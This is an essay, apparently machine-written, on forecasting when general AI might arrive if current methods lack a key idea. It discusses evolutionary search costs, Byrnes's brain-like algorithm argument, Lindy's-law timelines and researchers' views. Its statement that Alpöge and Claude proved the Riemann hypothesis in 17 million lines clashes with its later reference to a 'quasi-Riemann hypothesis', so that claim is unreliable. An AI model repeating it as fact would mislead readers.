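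A small, quick test can still detect an important design. Each speedrun experiment used up to 5 × 10^18 FLOP, and a change as valuable as the transformer's 28-fold advantage over the LSTM at 10^17 FLOP would be obvious. Small tests are more likely to miss ideas that help only in very large models, and abilities that the score doesn't measure. A new way to remember things for months might not improve the result of a five-minute test of next-word prediction, and might even make it slightly worse.

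A longer test could require each candidate to learn a job for a month on one chip, at $3 an hour. Testing 10,000 candidates would cost about $22 million, which many companies could afford. Testing the 10^13 candidates of AutoML-Zero's largest experiments would cost about $2 × 10^16, nearly 200 times the world's annual economic output. An automated search for a better way of learning is therefore affordable if a model or a researcher can suggest candidates that are worth a month's test. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects people to write such a learning algorithm and to use automated search mainly to tune it. The agents of 2026 are already good at that tuning, but their successful suggestions for training language models have so far stayed close to known methods.

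## If current methods lack something essential, how long would it take to find?

If scaling falls short because general AI needs an idea that current methods lack, people wouldn't necessarily have to search for that idea blindly. They invented gradient descent and the transformer with far less computation than evolution used, and they might invent the next method too. The wait would then depend on how quickly people, perhaps with AI's help, come up with the right ideas. Estimates range from a few years to many decades.

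### Why people might design the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that evolution is a poor model of AI development. Under that model, engineers would write an outer search, which would then design an intelligent program that nobody understood. Byrnes instead expects engineers to write the learning algorithm themselves, doing the job that evolution did. He compares their code to the genome and a training run to a lifetime of learning.

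He argues partly from history. People who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding thousands of body plans. People also wrote every well-known learning algorithm.

He also argues that automated design works best for programs that take little computing time to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier is a good example, because it runs thousands of times a second and has to capture messy details such as the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm has neither property. It can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, and it relies on a few simple principles, for instance that something seen once will probably turn up again. A classifier that processes 1,000 pictures a second can get through 86 million in a day, while running a three-week training process 86 million times on one cluster would take about five million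 years.

The historical argument is weaker than it was. Google DeepMind has since used an automated search to find a reinforcement learning rule that beat hand-designed ones, and nobody designed the way language models learn from their prompts, which comes from pretraining. Byrnes acknowledged the second case when he discussed GPT-3, but doubted that this kind of learning was enough for general AI. People still chose the overall design in both cases, so his main point still holds. The amount of computation evolution used is a poor guide to how much a designed algorithm would need.

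Byrnes adds that evolution may have been slow for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Early humans gained little by sharing ideas unless others were listening, and vice versa. AI developers, by contrast, start with a whole culture's worth of ideas.

### A simple algorithm that nobody has found

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" which language models lack. Byrnes's evidence is the cerebral cortex, which he describes as a mostly uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million similar units. With this same design, humans invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex's layers work, but no simulation based on them does anything very impressive.

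Byrnes guesses that an AI built on this algorithm would need a thousandth of the training compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22, or about eight months on one data-centre chip running at 10^15 FLOP per second. At $3 an hour, a training run would cost about $17,000, and testing 10,000 designs would cost $170 million. Even a fairly wasteful search would then be affordable, as long as people could narrow the options to thousands. But the guess depends on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the post.

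Byrnes argues that such a valuable algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it yet, because people can miss simple ideas for a long time, as they did with wheels on suitcases. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. About 17 months later, Alpöge and Claude had a proof. So a problem that has long gone unsolved may still be solved soon, especially now that AI can help. The proof is 17 million lines long, which doesn't support Byrnes's hunch that hard problems often have simple answers, though someone may find a shorter proof.

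A related objection, from a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, is that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, so there is little reason to expect it in the next five or ten years. Another reader answers that large training runs have only recently become cheap. This reply is good if the missing idea needs big experiments, but weaker if Byrnes is right that it needs very little compute.

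A longer reply to Byrnes argues that a simple idea can still take years to develop. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but researchers needed many years to work out what to put in it. The reply also predicts that early versions of a brain-like algorithm will be inefficient and will appear combined with language models. If so, the missing idea might arrive in stages, each useful enough to pay for the next.

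Byrnes expects the new kind of AI in "probably 5 to 25 years" and stresses that nobody knows. He thinks language models will help find it only in the way ordinary research software does. That limited role is harder to believe after AI's original work in mathematics in 2026, although AI agents haven't yet shown the same originality in AI research.

In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes admits that he would probably have been surprised by how much language models can now do. He also regrets having said they would "plateau", since they may keep improving at some things, as chess programs do, without ever becoming good at others. For example, he thinks they can't build up knowledge over many generations, as people did when they invented mathematics. A model that trained on its own conclusions would also learn its own mistakes, which would lead to more mistakes.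 In the discussion below the interview, a reader suggests checking the conclusions with experiments and human reviewers before the model trains on them. Proof checkers already do this for mathematics, but many other fields have no equivalent.

### Is original thought the scarce input?

Carl Shulman gives a reason to expect general AI fairly soon even if nobody knows what it requires. In an interview that TsviBT quotes, he says the compute used for machine learning has been growing four times as fast as it did for most of AI's history. Developers are therefore trying new amounts of compute unusually quickly, which gives them an unusually high chance each year of reaching the amount that general AI needs.

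Suppose the required training compute is between 10^26 and 10^41 FLOP, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Training compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so each year covers nearly 5% of the range. If compute grew a quarter as fast, each year would cover just over 1%.

Benson-Tilsen accepts the logic but says it holds only if all the necessary inputs are growing. He thinks the scarcest input is original thought about what intelligence is, and that it is growing much more slowly than compute. There are many new AI researchers, but they tend to think alike, and many work on extending existing methods. Some insights also depend on earlier ones, so doubling the number of researchers won't halve the wait.

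He uses a programming example to explain why faster tools might not help much. Suppose a task has three parts, which take 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. Cutting the largest part to 1% of the original total makes the whole task almost twice as fast. Cutting it further to 0.1% makes almost no difference, because the other two parts still take as long as before. If AI makes experiments take almost no time but doesn't help people think of new theories, research will speed up once and then stop accelerating.

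Tsvi Benson-Tilsen told Demski in 2025 that most researchers never have the kind of idea he means, and that even a great genius has only a few. He gave the leading companies' current work less than a 4% chance of producing general AI by 2030.

Demski thinks the companies are more adaptable than this. They changed course in 2022, when they began training models on human ratings, and again in 2024, when they trained them to reason about problems with checkable answers. A failed attempt costs money, but the company can try something else. He does expect progress to slow after about 2030 if there is no more money for larger training runs.

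It is hard to tell who is right, because nobody knows how many new ideas are still needed. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a small reason not to assume there are many, since its proof turned out to need no new concepts. Intelligence could be similar, although a theory of intelligence lacks the precise target that a proof has.

### Why a big evolution might disappoint

Shulman thinks that if nobody has the right ideas, enough compute would eventually make a very large evolutionary search possible. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees, but expects the first attempts to produce almost nothing, either because life wouldn't get started or because the creatures wouldn't get far beyond the abilities their designers had built in. POET and AdA support this to some extent, since both ran out of new challenges or abilities fairly quickly.

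More detailed physics might help, but would take more compute. The obvious shortcuts could also remove something that intelligence needed to evolve. For example, a simulation without hunger would take less compute, but hunger may be one of the reasons animals learned to plan. Some of evolution's apparent waste may therefore have helped produce intelligence, which casts doubt on the hope of making the search ten or 25 orders of magnitude more efficient than nature's.

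Time is another problem, because each generation can start only after the one before it has been tested. Extra computers can test more candidates at once, but they can't shorten the chain of generations. Our ancestors went through about 300,000 generations after the split from chimpanzees. If testing each generation took a month, repeating that stretch would take 25,000 years, and even at an hour per generation it would take 34 years. Benson-Tilsen thinks that clever methods could probably shorten this, but that finding them would take new ideas.

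### How long between large advances?

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used Lindy's law to estimate when the next advance as big as the transformer will come. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old at the time, so he expects the next such advance in about nine more years.

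The rule assumes that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. If a years have passed since the last one, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

P(wait > t) = a / (a + t)

For the transformer, a = 9. The chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, or 50%, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, so there is a 25% chance that the advance comes within three years. The chance of waiting more than 27 years is 9/36, or 25%.

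The answer depends heavily on which past advance one starts from:

| Last advance of the required size | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

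Alexander uses the two middle rows. He thinks general AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. Someone who thinks the whole field took a wrong turn before 2010 could reasonably choose the last row. The formula can't show which row to use, because choosing a starting date means deciding how large the missing advance is.

The dates also depend on hindsight. In 2017 the transformer looked like a good way to translate text, and its wider importance became obvious only later. The next important idea may already have been published, in which case the nine-year gap is over.

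A bigger problem is that the next advance may not be the right one. The transformer and reasoning models were both major steps, but neither produced general AI by itself. If two or three more advances are necessary, the wait gets much longer. The next table assumes that researchers work on all of them at once and that the waits are independent, each with a median of nine years. For two advances, the chance of having both within t years is (t/(9 + t))².

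| Ideas needed | 25% chance of having them all within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 9 years |
| 2 | 9 years | 22 years |
| 3 | 15 years | 35 years |

Ideas that build on one another are even less likely to arrive quickly. Benson-Tilsen suggests modeling them with an Erlang distribution, which adds up several random waits in a row. If each idea has a constant chance of arriving and a median wait of nine years, two in a row have a median wait of about 22 years. The chance that both have arrived reaches 25% after 12 years, compared with nine years for a single idea with the same 22-year median.

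Alexander thinks his estimate is more likely to be too long than too short. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to help them. In his view, companies have little reason to risk a new approach while the current one keeps improving. If progress stopped, they could spend a few months trying ideas others had already proposed. They also already have the hardware to scale up a new approach, whereas scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT.

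Benson-Tilsen doubts that existing research already contains the solutions general AI needs. People often say that general AI just needs memory, self-play or continual learning, and then treat the first paper on the subject as having supplied it. The published methods may have the right names without being powerful enough. AlphaZero, for example, learned by playing against copies of itself, but children's play and the competition among evolving animals are much richer.

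General AI could be close even if it requires a new idea, because a large advance could come in the next few years. The estimated chance of such an advance within three years is 25%, so it will probably take longer, and the wait grows quickly with each additional idea required.

### What do researchers think is missing?

In a 2025 survey of AI researchers for a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. Opinions may have changed since the mathematical results of 2026. The survey result also doesn't show whether the missing part is a small addition or a completely new method, and it doesn't support the claim that only blind search could find it.

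Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the main problem is that models generalise far worse than people. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), he said in November 2025 that more data and compute would still bring progress, but probably not leaps like those of the previous decade. He described 2012–2020 as an age of research and 2020–2025 as an age of scaling, and thinks research now matters most again.

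Sutskever still wants large computers for that research. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported in July that his company, SSI, would get some of Nvidia's newest hardware. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion and that its first model might be close. There was also an unverified rumour that a smaller laboratory had made a breakthrough in continual learning, which current models lack. Many people took that laboratory to be SSI.

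Yann LeCun thinks AI systems should start by learning how the world works from sight and sound rather than text, and then use that knowledge to predict the results of their actions. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, his design compresses visual input into a more abstract description and makes predictions about that instead of predicting every pixel. A robot using one version moved objects it had never seen before. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop the approach.

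IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* gives Yann LeCun's best-known argument. A large language model trains on more text than a person could read in half a million years, but a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes in 16,000 waking hours. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 60 trillion bytes at four bytes per token. A child's eyes would have to supply roughly one megabyte per second to match that in 16,000 hours.

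The comparison gives a good reason to train on video, but it weakens a different argument against current methods. If a child really uses as much data as a language model, the amount the model needs isn't evidence that it lacks a better learning algorithm. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, though, so the useful amount may be far smaller.

Sutton said in his interview with Patel that language models lack goals and a way to learn from the results of their actions. His former student David Silver left Google DeepMind and raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence by trial and error without imitating human data. AlphaZero is the best evidence that this can work, but a board game gives a clear result after every match. Outside games, a system that starts with no human knowledge may get almost no rewards to learn from, which was the problem with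 Karpathy's early web agent, so Silver's approach will need some other source of stepping stones.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less sure that anything is missing. He gives a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still needed. Combining this with Alexander's formula gives a rough forecast. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no idea is missing, a 25% chance that one is, and a 25% chance that two are. The chance that researchers will have everything they need within ten years is then

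0.5 + 0.25 × (10/19) + 0.25 × (10/19)² ≈ 0.70

Most of that 70% comes from the chance that nothing is missing, so the forecast depends much more on Hassabis's judgement than on the formula. The forecast also leaves out the time needed to turn the ideas into a working system.

Toby Ord is more cautious. When Wiblin (2026) interviewed him in July, his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He uses a demanding definition, under which AI could take over the world if it wanted to and would at least double the speed of scientific progress. His main uncertainty is whether the remaining work consists of many small improvements to current systems ("hill climbing") or needs rare creative ideas. One example he gives of such an idea is connectionism, which holds that intelligence can come from networks of simple units.

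Ord didn't think models had yet shown that they could produce ideas like that. They could prove a theorem within an existing theory, but Claude Shannon had to invent information theory before anyone could ask its central questions. The local smoothing proof, which came after the interview, introduced a new kind of equation. That is some evidence of creativity, but it is a long way from founding a new field. If hill climbing is enough, Ord thinks progress could be explosive, and he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months.
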